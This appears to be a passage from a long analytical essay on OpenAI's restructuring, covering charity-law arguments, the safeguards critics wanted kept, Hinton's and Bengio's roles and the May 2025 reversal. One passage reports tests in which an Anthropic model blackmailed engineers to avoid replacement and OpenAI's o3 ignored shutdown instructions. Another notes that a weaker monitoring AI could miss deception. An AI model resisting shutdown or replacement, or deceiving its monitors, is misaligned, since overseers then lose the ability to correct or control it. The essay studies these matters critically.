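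The Delaware Supreme Court did not have to draw this line in the Kirby case, because the foundation could support almost any religious, charitable, scientific, literary or educational cause, and exchanging its shares for others of similar value did not affect that. OpenAI's articles state a much narrower purpose, and control of a leading AI company is not interchangeable with other investments. That gave the signatories a better argument than Oberly had. But they were relying on a case that the directors had won, and asking the attorneys general to apply the standard to a very different kind of deal.

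The judgment also helps explain why the signatories wanted to know so much about the directors' personal interests. If a charity's directors have a personal interest in a deal, they have to prove that the price and their conduct were fair, unless an independent committee approves the deal, in which case the attorney general has to prove the case against it. It therefore mattered whether Altman or other directors would receive shares in the new company. The judges also wrote that an attorney general who fails to challenge such a deal effectively ratifies it on the public's behalf, so Delaware's attorney general could not stay neutral by doing nothing.

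### The six safeguards

In his May 2023 Senate testimony, Altman listed the features of OpenAI's structure that kept it focused on its mission. The signatories based a table of six safeguards largely on this testimony and added the Charter's stop-and-assist commitment. They answered "yes" to all six for the existing structure. Their answers for the December 2024 plan were less certain, and the last column here gives the basis for each.

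| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan | Basis for the answer about the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No | Known, from Delaware's PBC law |
| Leaders have a duty to the purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | Known, from Delaware's PBC law |
| A cap limits investors' profits, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Yes | "Rumored no" | Press reports |
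| OpenAI commits to a majority-independent board | Yes | "Unknown" | OpenAI had not said |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | "No by default" | Inference from the plan |
| OpenAI keeps the stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | "Unknown" | OpenAI had not said |

The definite answers about profit and directors' duties were the most important ones, and they follow from the differences between the duties of a charity's directors and those of a PBC's directors. In their conclusion, though, the signatories wrote that the new company would have "legal duties to prioritize shareholder returns". That is too strong, because a PBC's directors have to balance those returns against the public benefit, as the signatories had explained earlier in the letter.

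The signatories relied on news reports that recent investors had made their funding conditional on removing the profit caps. They also quoted a 2021 interview in which Altman said that, with very powerful AI systems, "you do not want an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely". Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether its new plan would preserve some version of the caps. It was also unclear how independent the new company's board would be. Reports conflicted on whether Altman would receive shares, and he denied a rumour that he would get 7%.

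The entry on AGI concerns who controls the technology rather than who receives the profits. If the nonprofit owned AGI, it could subsidise access to it or even hand it to a public body. OpenAI had not said who would own AGI under its plan, but the PBC would run the business, so the signatories reasonably assumed it would own the technology too. The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were discussing whether to end the restriction on Microsoft's access to AGI.

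Altman had once described the ability to stop competing and help another project as an advantage of nonprofit control. The signatories doubted that a promise from the PBC to do the same would be worth much, because the PBC could easily drop it later for reasons unrelated to the mission.

Some of the table's answers for the existing structure were rather generous, since the profit caps reportedly rose each year and the agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI in terms of profit. The table is a fair guide to what OpenAI had promised, but not to how well each promise would have worked.

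### Could any price make up for lost control?

The California petitioners' *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025) also sought to halt the restructuring, but it asked for the full value of the charitable assets to go to one or more independent nonprofits. *Not for Private Gain* did not treat fair market value as the main issue. A charity has to use its assets for its own purpose, however worthy the alternatives are. The letter argued that money could in principle buy some influence over AGI, but that no sum could now buy as much as the nonprofit already had.

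OpenAI had not even promised to spend the money on AGI rather than on causes such as health care. The signatories compared this to a hypothetical nonprofit whose mission was to make nuclear technology safe and beneficial, but which sold control of the Manhattan Project to a business in 1943 to pursue other charitable work.

The comparison shows why a large donation to hospitals would not fulfil OpenAI's purpose. It is less convincing about how much control of OpenAI was worth. The Manhattan Project was the only American project to build an atomic bomb, but OpenAI was one of several companies trying to build AGI, and its board could not make the others slow down.

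The signatories also cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case in which the state's attorney general sued to stop the Milton Hershey School Trust from selling its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. The court found that even a premium for control would not be adequate compensation. This is a closer parallel in one respect, because the court objected even though the trust would have received a great deal of money. However, the ruling was not binding in Delaware or California, and the signatories presented it only as instructive. The court also gave weight to the "symbiotic relationship" between that particular trust and company.

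Lovely was broadly sympathetic to the letter but suggested a possible exception in Obsolete. If OpenAI slowed down for safety, its competitors could overtake it. A truly independent organisation with $150 billion, half of OpenAI's valuation at the time, might therefore do more for OpenAI's mission by lobbying for binding national and international safeguards. Spending 5% of the $150 billion a year would come to $7.5 billion, compared with about $2.6 million in grants that OpenAI's nonprofit reported for the 2023 tax year.

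The objection is serious. A board can stop its own company from releasing a dangerous model, but laws can apply to every company. Control is also of little use if the board is afraid to exercise it, and the events of November 2023 had given OpenAI's directors good reason to be afraid. If a foundation had a realistic chance of bringing about strong international rules, it could well be worth more to humanity than control of OpenAI.

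The idea also has problems. American tax law restricts how much lobbying charities can do, so the foundation could not freely spend its billions on campaigning for new laws. If it held most of its wealth in OpenAI shares, strict regulation might make it poorer. And it would have to persuade governments to act, while the nonprofit already had a legal right to give OpenAI orders.

OpenAI was not offering anything like this, and the existing board would have negotiated the deal. Lovely acknowledged that the idea might sound far-fetched, but he found it no more so than the idea that this board was genuinely representing the public. His example suggests that the signatories went too far in saying that no price could ever be enough, but it does not help OpenAI's case for its own plan.

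The nonprofit could also have money without giving up control. The signatories pointed out that it was already free to make grants and already had an economic interest worth billions. OpenAI described the deal as an exchange of that interest for shares in the PBC. Even people who thought the nonprofit could sell its control for the right price could object if the shares were worth only as much as the old interest, because the nonprofit would then be giving up control for nothing.

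### OpenAI's case on capital, talent and China

OpenAI's main argument, set out in a court filing on 9 April, was that its competitors could all offer conventional shares, which attracted both investors and the people it wanted to hire. In their response to the petitioners on 15 May, its lawyers added that GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier. They said that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025 and Google $75 billion, and that many potential investors in OpenAI's recent funding rounds had declined to invest because of its structure.

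The signatories accepted that the existing structure put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, but argued that this was by design, since OpenAI's purpose was not to win market share. They also treated the profit caps and nonprofit control as separate issues. In their view, OpenAI had not explained why the simpler capital structure investors wanted required the nonprofit to give up control, when the board could already consider investors' interests wherever that served the mission.

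This was probably the most effective part of their reply. OpenAI did need capital, but that did not show that the nonprofit had to lose control. On 5 May, OpenAI (2025) announced a revised plan that left the nonprofit in charge. It is harder to say how much investment OpenAI had lost because of the old structure. In Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, Lovely contrasts the lawyers' account with a Bloomberg report that the October 2024 funding round was oversubscribed. Both could be true, since some investors may have turned OpenAI down while others competed for a place.

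In his own statement, Zingales doubted that even the caps did much to hinder fundraising, because the limit was 100 times the investment. Later investors had lower caps, but someone who invested at OpenAI's March 2025 valuation of $300 billion would reach an eightfold cap only if the company's value rose to about $2.4 trillion, ignoring dilution from new shares. Investors may have objected to the unfamiliar terms as much as to the limit itself.

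The signatories said little about talent except that recruiting good people helps the mission only indirectly. They could have made the stronger point that nonprofit control itself helped OpenAI recruit. The former employees' court brief called that structure critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain staff, and OpenAI's own lawyers later quoted the description with approval. The structure had evidently attracted some people, even if others wanted ordinary shares. But OpenAI hired its first researchers when its rivals were spending far less, so its early success does not prove that a sense of mission would have been enough to attract staff in 2025.

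OpenAI could also argue that its mission required it to beat its competitors. The signatories answered that this would be true only if humanity was better off with OpenAI in the lead, and they cited press reports suggesting otherwise. OpenAI had reportedly cut the time and resources for safety testing and rushed tests to meet a launch date. It had promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the safety of future AI systems but had not delivered it. It had called for regulation in public while lobbying to weaken it in private, and pressed departing employees to sign very restrictive non-disparagement agreements.

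They also accused Altman of inconsistency over computing power. He had said that limiting the world's supply might become important, while privately seeking trillions of dollars to expand it with "U.S. adversaries". That phrase is an overstatement, because the talks involved the government of the United Arab Emirates, an American partner.

The list gives good reasons not to assume that OpenAI would be the most responsible developer of AGI. It does not show that OpenAI was worse than other companies, because the signatories did not examine any others. They mainly argued that OpenAI's legal duty to humanity set it apart from its competitors, and that it made no sense to give up that duty in order to beat them. In *OpenAI Wants to Go For-Profit. Experts Say Regulators Should Step In*, Booth quotes Gandhi making the same point by comparing OpenAI to a conservation charity that wants to become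 a logging company because other logging companies exist.

In a footnote, the signatories raised the objection that a poor safety record under nonprofit control could equally suggest that nonprofit control did not work. They replied that the existing structure at least gave the authorities a commitment to enforce, and that the authorities should respond to violations by enforcing it. That is a good reason to keep the commitment, but enforcement depends on attorneys general being willing and able to judge how carefully an AI company tests its products.

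In March 2025, OpenAI had told the White House's science office that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America in AI by 2030. The signatories expected OpenAI to use this to argue for the restructuring, and replied that it was not the only leading American AI company. If an American company had to reach AGI first, they wrote, OpenAI could give its computing power, staff and technology to another company or to the US government, which would be in the spirit of its stop-and-assist commitment. They added that a company focused on profit might even damage American interests, citing the chipmaker Nvidia, which was lobbying for looser controls on exports to China.

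This shows that America could win without OpenAI winning. But the signatories concluded too quickly that OpenAI should therefore help a rival. Computers and software are fairly easy to transfer, but researchers can refuse to move, and several strong American companies may make more progress than one. The Charter also promises help only to a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, so a rival would not qualify just by being American.

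In another footnote, the signatories conceded that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly. They objected that OpenAI had promised to meet a higher standard, had benefited from that promise, and now wanted to abandon it under the kind of pressure it was meant to resist. Hinton had argued much the same in December. The concession makes their case narrower but easier to defend. They did not have to show that every for-profit AI company was dangerous, and pointing out that Anthropic and xAI were PBCs did not rebut their argument.

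### What the signatories asked for and how OpenAI replied

The signatories wanted Bonta and Jennings to put 13 questions to OpenAI. Some were about the board's reasoning, such as what alternatives it had considered and why safeguards that Altman praised in May 2023 had become obstacles by September 2024. The signatories also asked whether the board had formally approved investments that depended on the restructuring, and whether any director would receive shares. They wanted to see OpenAI's internal estimates of what profits above the caps might be worth.

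Another question was whether OpenAI believed that its rivals did not share its mission, and that humanity would be in danger if one of them built AGI first. If OpenAI said yes, it would have to justify a serious accusation against companies with the same legal form that it wanted for itself. If it said no, it would have a harder time explaining why staying ahead of them was worth giving up nonprofit control.

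They then asked the attorneys general to stop the plan and preserve the main safeguards. They also wanted more people, including OpenAI's directors and parties with a special interest, to be able to enforce OpenAI's duty to its mission. The public would then not have to depend entirely on two elected officials.

Simply blocking the plan would not be enough, they argued, because the existing safeguards had not stopped OpenAI's management from trying to remove them. They asked for several changes to the board:

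- The attorneys general should seek the removal of any director found to have undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring.
- Most directors should have no personal interest, direct or indirect, in the for-profit business.
- The board should have enough expertise, staff and money to oversee a company with thousands of employees.
- Management should promptly tell the board about any activity that might conflict with the mission, and answer its questions in detail.
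- The attorneys general, or an independent body that they appointed, should oversee these changes.

Removing directors was the most drastic request, but it had some support in a footnote to *Oberly v. Kirby*, where the Delaware Supreme Court wrote that courts have the power and the duty to remove a charity's director who has been faithless to it. The requests for staff and information were less drastic but may have mattered more in practice. A board with no analysts of its own has to rely on the company's managers to tell it when a model is unsafe, and those managers have an interest in releasing the model.

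OpenAI said in a short statement to reporters that its nonprofit would "be strengthened" and that any changes would help the broader public benefit from AI. It said its for-profit arm would become a PBC like Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", and xAI, but, unlike them, would support a nonprofit, which would grow with the business. OpenAI also referred Goldman to the commission it had set up to advise on its charitable work.

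The remark about Anthropic was wrong. After Goldman's article, the group behind the letter pointed out that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed it worked at Anthropic. OpenAI had made the same remark about the twelve former employees who filed the court brief, and it may have reused the line without checking. The group later told Obsolete that none of its signatories worked for an OpenAI competitor and that it had received no money from one.

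OpenAI's statement also did not address the signatories' main objection, that the nonprofit would no longer be able to tell the company what to do. In Booth's article, Russell called this power an "off-switch" and said that OpenAI was proposing to disable it. The statement described how much the nonprofit would gain from the company's success, but did not mention who would be able to stop the company.

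## What Hinton and Bengio each signed and argued

Hinton was one of the critics OpenAI was answering in April 2025. Bengio was not, although one news outlet put his name beside Hinton's.

### The record of signatures

Hinton's name is on the published list of signatories to Not for Private Gain. On 28 April he wrote on X that he had signed a letter asking Bonta and Jennings to halt the restructuring, in a post reproduced by Benzinga (2025). Bengio is not on the list. Booth and the Associated Press story in Newsday named Hinton but did not mention Bengio.

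SiliconANGLE's article of 23 April probably merged the April 2025 letter with *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the June 2024 letter about whistleblowing. It attributed the 2025 letter to Hinton, Bengio, Russell and 11 people from OpenAI, four of them anonymous current employees and seven former employees. Those are the three endorsers and 11 OpenAI signatories of the 2024 letter. The 2025 letter had no anonymous signatories and no current OpenAI employees. The article also listed Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, who signed only the 2024 letter, and quoted several sentences from that letter as if they were new. Other details, such as Hinton's remark about Musk, do come from April 2025. Six months later, SiliconANGLE (2025) correctly described Hinton and Bengio as endorsers of the employees' letter.

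One of the misplaced sentences was the employees' statement that special governance structures were not enough to change AI companies' incentives. Anyone who relied on the article would have thought that the people defending OpenAI's structure had dismissed such structures in the same letter.

Neither Hinton nor Bengio was among the five people who signed the follow-up letter to the attorneys general in May 2025. In August, more than 100 people and organisations signed an open letter to OpenAI. Encode (2025), one of the groups involved, counted more than 50 professors and nine former members of OpenAI's team among the signatories. Its announcement lists nine notable people, starting with Hinton, but not Bengio. Al-Sibai's news report, *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*, names Hinton, Gary Marcus, Jacob Hilton and Helen Toner, but also not Bengio. He very probably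 did not sign, since organisers who wanted attention would hardly have left out a Turing Award winner, although the announcement names only a small part of the list.

Bengio does not appear to have signed any 2025 appeal to either attorney general. Both he and Hinton signed a statement against developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry. The statement did not address who should control OpenAI.

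| Date | Document | Hinton | Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Employees' letter on the right to warn | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| December 2024 | Statements supporting Encode's court brief | Contributed | Did not contribute |
| April 2025 | Letter to the attorneys general | Signed | Did not sign |
| May 2025 | Follow-up letter to the attorneys general | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| August 2025 | Letter to OpenAI | Signed | Not among the signatories named in the announcement |
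| October 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | Signed | Signed |

### Hinton's reasons

In a two-sentence statement issued with the April letter, Hinton wrote that he liked OpenAI's mission and wanted the company to "execute that mission instead of enriching their investors". He added that he was happy to see an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission "that does not involve Elon Musk". Five days later, he wrote on X that he wanted to stop OpenAI from "completely gutting" the mission.

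In December Hinton had argued mainly about broken promises and the example they would set. In April he was more concerned with whom the company would serve. He didn't explain either time how nonprofit control would make AI safer, but other signatories of the April letter did. Page Hedley told the Associated Press that the new structure would increase the pressure to rush out products and leave nobody who could tell the company not to. Anish Tondwalkar, who worked on OpenAI's technical team until 2024, warned that the stop-and-assist commitment and OpenAI's duty to the public could "vanish overnight". Nisan Stiennon, an engineer there from 2018 to 2020, said OpenAI might one day build technology that "could get us all killed", and that its duty to humanity meant it could not give up nonprofit control.

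Hinton's contrast between the mission and enriching investors is a little too simple. The 2019 structure already allowed investors large profits, and OpenAI could reply that it had to reward investors to pay for the mission at all. But the December 2024 plan would have changed whether the mission or investors' profits came first when they conflicted. Hinton's objection is probably best read as being about that change, since the letter he signed accepted investor profits as long as OpenAI capped them and put the mission first.

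### Why it helped to keep Musk out of it

Musk was both suing OpenAI and competing with it, and Bonta's office had just turned him away partly for that reason. Anyone who defended nonprofit control risked looking like an ally of a competitor, and OpenAI had reason to encourage that impression. It was still making the point a year later, in April 2026, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to both attorneys general that Musk had repeatedly tried to "wrest control of the nonprofit for his personal gain", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). That accusation would be much harder to make against Hinton, a retired professor who did not run an AI company.

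There was also a political reason. Bonta and Jennings are elected Democrats, and Obsolete pointed out that Musk's move to the far right had made him toxic to many in their party. Acting on a request from Hinton and the other signatories would not look like doing Musk a favour.

Leaving Musk out also did very little harm to the critics' legal position. As Booth noted, the attorneys general had a clear legal interest in the case, while Musk's was questionable.

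The separation was not complete, however, because Hinton's December statement had supported Encode's brief in Musk's lawsuit. In April, Hinton welcomed a way to make the same demand without having to defend Musk, who had first taken it to court.

### Bengio's doubts about investors

Bengio gave his view of OpenAI in a Financial Times interview, which Ars Technica republished on 3 June 2025. *“Godfather” of AI calls out latest models for lying to users* (Criddle, 2025) is mostly about how AI systems behave. In one test with a fictitious scenario, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic blackmailed engineers to avoid being replaced. In another test, OpenAI's o3 model ignored explicit instructions to shut down. Bengio found such incidents "very scary". He said competition was pushing the leading laboratories to make AI more capable without investing enough in safety research.

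Bengio said he did not have confidence that OpenAI would stick to its mission. He explained that a company that wants to grow very fast has to persuade people to invest a lot of money, "and they want to see a return on ...". He thought nonprofits did not have this misaligned incentive. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* adds that he pointed to OpenAI's decision in 2024 to disband its superalignment team, the safety group to which it had promised a share of its computing power.

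Hinton argued about what OpenAI owed the public, while Bengio predicted what it would do. In the interview, Bengio did not call the restructuring unlawful or ask anyone to stop it. OpenAI had announced a month before the interview that the nonprofit would stay in control, yet Bengio still did not trust the company to keep to its mission. His distrust makes sense if the trouble comes from OpenAI's need for money, because a board can have full legal control of a company and still depend on investors for the next funding round. If Bengio is right, OpenAI's difficulties began when it first took investors' money in 2019, well before the plan that Hinton opposed.

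The conditions investors had attached to OpenAI's two latest funding rounds support his argument, because they show that the investors' wish for returns was already affecting how the company was organised.

But Bengio was too generous to nonprofits. Donors do not expect a profit, but they have views about what their money should achieve. Criddle noted that many of Bengio's own donors belong to the effective altruism movement, which critics say focuses on hypothetical catastrophes and neglects present harms such as bias. Nonprofits can also join a race despite having no shareholders, as OpenAI did in 2015 when it set out to compete with Google. Still, a donor who dislikes what a nonprofit does can usually only stop giving, while OpenAI's investors had negotiated a right to take money back.

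### How LawZero applied the same reasoning

Bengio gave the interview to launch LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal. In its launch statement, LawZero (2025) said it had chosen to be a nonprofit to be "insulated from market and government pressures". It began with about 15 researchers and nearly $30 million in donations. The donors included the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the foundation Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences, funded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Bengio said he would step down as scientific director of Mila to run LawZero.

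LawZero also wanted to build a "Scientist AI" that would learn to understand the world and answer questions truthfully, showing reasoning that people could check. The leading companies were concentrating instead on agents, systems that pursue goals by taking actions. In Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025), Bengio compared Scientist AI to a detached scientist, as opposed to a personal companion. One use would be to supervise other companies' agents by assessing whether each proposed answer or action was safe.

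This plan reduces the pressure from investors because LawZero has no shareholders to pay and its researchers can do useful work without winning customers from ChatGPT. It is also very cheap by industry standards. Bengio told Axios that $30 million would pay for about 18 months of basic research. OpenAI had expected to lose more than that every three days in 2024.

Axios warned that LawZero might later struggle to raise larger sums, as OpenAI had. Bengio did not see this as an obstacle, and by January 2026 the Gates Foundation was among LawZero's supporters, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI also started as a nonprofit, raised more than four times as much in donations as LawZero began with, and still decided within four years that it needed investors.

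LawZero can avoid the same outcome if its research stays cheap, which is not guaranteed. A supervising system much less capable than the agent it checks could easily miss the sort of deception Bengio fears. If the system has to keep up with the best agents, LawZero may eventually need far more computing power than its donors can pay for.

### Holding OpenAI to its promise or building outside it

Hinton's approach had the advantage of targeting one of the leading developers of AI, with some 400 million weekly users in April 2025. If the attorneys general agreed with the critics, they could take OpenAI to court. But charity law did not cover competitors such as Anthropic and xAI, and it could not make OpenAI's directors willing to use their powers.

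Bengio could start LawZero without persuading an attorney general or OpenAI's directors. It can fund research that investors would find unprofitable and publish results that would embarrass a company with products to sell, but it has no power over OpenAI. Even if the Scientist AI works, other companies will have to choose to use it, including when following its assessments would mean not releasing something profitable. By Bengio's own argument, their investors will probably push them not to.

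The two approaches could complement each other. A board with a legal duty to humanity could order the company to use an outside system like LawZero's, even if that delayed a product. This would also give the board some of the independent expertise the April signatories had asked for.

Hinton's approach was more urgent than Bengio's in 2025. Bengio could start a nonprofit in any year, but OpenAI's restructuring would be very hard to reverse once the company had given up nonprofit control and issued ordinary shares. The October statement on superintelligence suggests that both men also wanted limits on every company, which neither approach could provide.

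### Was Hinton's position consistent?

In June 2024 Hinton and Bengio endorsed the view in the employees' letter that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could not sufficiently change AI companies' incentive to avoid oversight. Less than a year later, Hinton signed a letter defending OpenAI's "bespoke legal structure" as fundamental to its purpose.

They are consistent, because a safeguard can be insufficient and still worth keeping. Suppose OpenAI's nonprofit board would stop only one dangerous release in five. That would be inadequate, but without the board all five would go ahead. Removing the board would make sense only if OpenAI offered something that reduced the danger more, or if the board was causing harm. The April signatories argued that OpenAI had offered nothing comparable.

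The 2024 letter's main complaint was that AI companies faced no effective government oversight. OpenAI's structure was unusual because it gave two government officials some authority over the company, and the December 2024 plan would have ended most of that authority. Someone who doubted in 2024 that companies would restrain themselves therefore had a good reason in 2025 to protect one of the few legal powers outsiders had over any of them. Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo signed both letters as former OpenAI employees, so they evidently saw no conflict between the two.

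But a weak safeguard can do harm if people trust it too much. A senator who believed Altman's 2023 testimony about OpenAI's safeguards had less reason to want new laws. By defending the same structure, critics could in principle have delayed the government oversight that was missing, according to the 2024 letter.

The April signatories admitted that the existing safeguards were "apparently not enough" and asked for a stronger, better-informed board. Hinton's own short statement includes no such warning, so someone who read only that might conclude that keeping the nonprofit in charge would solve the problem. His signature on the full letter is better evidence of what he supported. Not For Private Gain, the group behind the letter, took a similar view of the October 2025 settlement. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "inherently contrary" to the charitable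 mission but still a substantial improvement on the original plan.

Bengio's distrust of OpenAI is consistent with the letter he endorsed in 2024. His reliance on LawZero's legal form to protect its research from outside pressure is harder to reconcile with that letter. He could answer that the employees had criticised structures meant to restrain financial incentives, whereas LawZero has no investors. That answer holds as long as donations cover LawZero's costs, and OpenAI could have given the same one until 2019.

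## OpenAI's May 2025 reversal and the argument over what control means

On 5 May 2025, twelve days after critics published the April letter, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC with ordinary stock, as OpenAI had proposed in December, and would have the same mission as the nonprofit. But the nonprofit would now control the PBC as well as own part of it.

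Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board, told reporters that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, and that at first they would probably be the nonprofit's own board members, according to O'Brien and Beaty (2025), in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*. He would not say how large the nonprofit's stake would be. PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* quotes him calling the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, a description critics soon disputed.

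### Altman's reasons and the influence of the April letter

Altman explained the decision in a letter to employees, which OpenAI published with the announcement. He wrote that the nonprofit would stay in control because of what OpenAI had heard from civic leaders and from the offices of both attorneys general. He said OpenAI still wanted a PBC because people wanted to use more AI than OpenAI could supply, and meeting that demand would take hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps eventually trillions.

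Altman gave a new reason for removing the profit caps. He wrote that they had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". The argument has some merit, because investors who dislike caps can take their money to a rival that has none. But if competition keeps profits modest, the caps will rarely apply, and keeping them would cost investors little. If Altman was wrong and OpenAI did come to dominate, the public would lose its claim on enormous profits.

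Altman told reporters that raising money might be easier for a "fully normal company", but that the new plan was "well over the bar" of what OpenAI needed. In practice, he now agreed with the April signatories, who had argued that OpenAI could offer investors simpler shares without ending nonprofit control.

It is unclear how much their letter contributed to the reversal. OpenAI conceded their main demand less than three weeks after they sent it, and Tong, in *Group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring raises concerns about new revamp plan*, described the letter as part of a "firestorm of criticism and legal challenges" that prompted the retreat. But neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general publicly singled out the letter. Both attorneys general's offices had been watching the restructuring since at least December, and the phrase "civic leaders" describes the California petitioners at least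 as well as Hinton and his co-signatories.

Musk's lawsuit may have mattered too. A week before the announcement, a judge had allowed some of his claims to go to trial. Altman reportedly said that the lawsuit had nothing to do with the change, but OpenAI would hardly have wanted to give Musk the credit. Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI’s retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*, plainly did not believe Altman's denial.

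OpenAI had also considered keeping some form of nonprofit control before April. The Financial Times reported in February that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which could have helped the company fend off Musk's takeover bid. The April letter probably added to the pressure and gave two officials a detailed legal argument for blocking the December plan, but the public record does not show that it changed the outcome. After the announcement, Bonta's office indicated that its review was not over, calling the restructuring "an ongoing matter".

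### The follow-up letter of 12 May

A week after the announcement, five members of the group behind the April letter, not including Hinton, wrote to Bonta and Jennings again. They were Page Hedley, the former OpenAI adviser; Tyler Whitmer and Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology; Nathan Calvin of Encode; and Michael Dorff, who teaches at UCLA's law school and has written a book about PBCs.

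In this second letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) said the new plan "might be a step in the right direction". However, the plan removed the profit caps, one of the six safeguards in the April letter, and did not by default secure the other five. The five authors focused on OpenAI's duty to put its mission first. The for-profit company's operating agreement contained that duty, and the nonprofit could enforce it because it managed the company.

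As sole manager, the nonprofit's board could make any decision about the business, such as dismissing an executive or cancelling a product launch. A shareholder in a corporation has far fewer powers, even with a majority of the votes. It can elect directors, remove them in some circumstances, and approve or reject fundamental changes such as a merger, but the directors are in charge of the business. The authors quoted a 2005 ruling by Delaware's Supreme Court describing shareholders' control as "often latent and indirect in form".

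Suppose OpenAI's safety staff warn that a model due for release next week could help people make biological weapons. If the nonprofit is the sole manager, its board can forbid the release. If the nonprofit is a shareholder, its board has to learn of the warning and then persuade the PBC's directors to stop the release. If they refuse, it has to replace them and hope that the new directors act in time. On 12 May it was uncertain whether the nonprofit would be able to replace the directors, because Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI had not yet decided this.

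New directors chosen by the nonprofit might not behave differently from the old ones, because they would have the same balancing duty. The authors argued in a footnote that replacements might therefore have to make the same choice as their predecessors, even if they expected to lose their seats for it.

That goes a little too far, given how much freedom balancing leaves directors. A nonprofit that chose its directors carefully would probably get the decisions it wanted most of the time. But Delaware law also permits a PBC's directors to choose profit over purpose, as Dorff and Whitmer wrote in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* (June 2025). The old duty would have protected the mission even from badly chosen directors, if someone enforced it.

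The attorneys general would also have less power to enforce it. They supervise the nonprofit and can reach the business only through the nonprofit's powers. While the nonprofit's board ran the company, they could hold that board responsible for the company's decisions. Under the new plan, they could challenge little more than how the nonprofit used its rights as a shareholder. Significant shareholders could still sue, but the authors knew of no reported case in which one had enforced a PBC's public benefit since Delaware passed its PBC law in 2013. Nobody could therefore say with much confidence how a court would decide such a lawsuit.

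Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, doubted that state attorneys general had the resources to oversee AI companies and proposed that Congress review and approve the corporate structures of leading laboratories. Congressional review could eventually provide better supervision, but it did not exist in May 2025. Hedley told Frazier that OpenAI's announcement had "little impact" on the group's concerns.

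As a remedy, the authors asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI state in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the corporation, that the PBC's directors and officers owed their first duty to the mission and the Charter. Delaware allows a corporation to write its own rules into this document. To enforce the duty, OpenAI would have to either give the nonprofit at least the powers it already had under the operating agreement, including the power to dismiss directors and executives, or set up outside oversight as independent and strong as that of the attorneys general.

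They also wanted the nonprofit's powers to survive later amendments and new share issues. Oreskovic had likewise warned that if OpenAI needed trillions of dollars and raised them by issuing shares, new investors could reduce the nonprofit's stake to almost nothing. The nonprofit's control would last only if it did not depend on the size of that stake.

OpenAI wanted a PBC partly because investors would recognise the form, and a clause that put the mission first would have made it less conventional. But investors who had accepted that priority in the old operating agreement would have had to explain why they could not accept it in the new company.

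An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the nonprofit would continue to control the PBC, "full stop", according to Semafor's *OpenAI's for-profit plan switch isn't enough, opponents say* (2025). This was true if control meant choosing the directors, but the opponents' main concern was what the law would require those directors to do.

### OpenAI's defence to California's attorney general

OpenAI made a much fuller case on 15 May, when its lawyers answered the California petition of 9 April. In their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they told Bonta that only the nonprofit would be able to appoint the PBC's directors, and that it could remove them at any time and for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent for significant decisions, including any change to its mission and any sale of the company.

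These are strong powers, and they settled the question that Bloomberg had left open. Directors who can lose their seats at any time without explanation have good reason to listen to whoever appointed them. Investors could own most of the company and still have no say in choosing its directors.

Besides its shares in the PBC, the nonprofit would have access to the company's technology, staff and cash. Access is weaker than ownership. Under the existing structure, the nonprofit was to own AGI, and the lawyers did not say that it still would.

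They also argued that the board had become stronger since the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Within months OpenAI had added five independent directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and created a whistleblower hotline. The directors now included Zico Kolter, who researches AI safety and heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

The lawyers presented conventional shares as necessary for the mission, because the investors OpenAI needed were either refusing to invest or making their investment conditional on a new structure. xAI had already raised more than $12 billion and was reportedly attracting more at a valuation of $120 billion. If OpenAI fell behind, a few companies with no charitable mission might end up with AGI. A balancing duty at a company that builds AGI could then do more good than a perfect duty at one that has stopped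 competing.

According to the lawyers, the petitioners had made several mistakes:

- OpenAI was not selling or converting the nonprofit. Control would not change hands, so there was no reason to put a price on it or to move the assets to another charity.
- California's action against nonprofit health providers in the 1990s had relied on laws written specifically for health facilities.
- The nonprofit had transferred assets to the for-profit company in 2019 at a fair value set by an independent valuation, and nobody had diverted the economic interests it received in return.
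- A charity may let staff and investors profit from a business that serves its purpose. The Mozilla Foundation, for example, controls the company that makes the Firefox browser.
- Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board and had never controlled OpenAI.

The claim that control would not change hands was the most important one, because it was a response to everyone who had asked for a fair price. But it holds only if the nonprofit keeps the control it already had. If the nonprofit gives up running the company and keeps only the right to choose who runs it, it has given up something valuable, and a fair exchange of its old interest for new shares should account for that.

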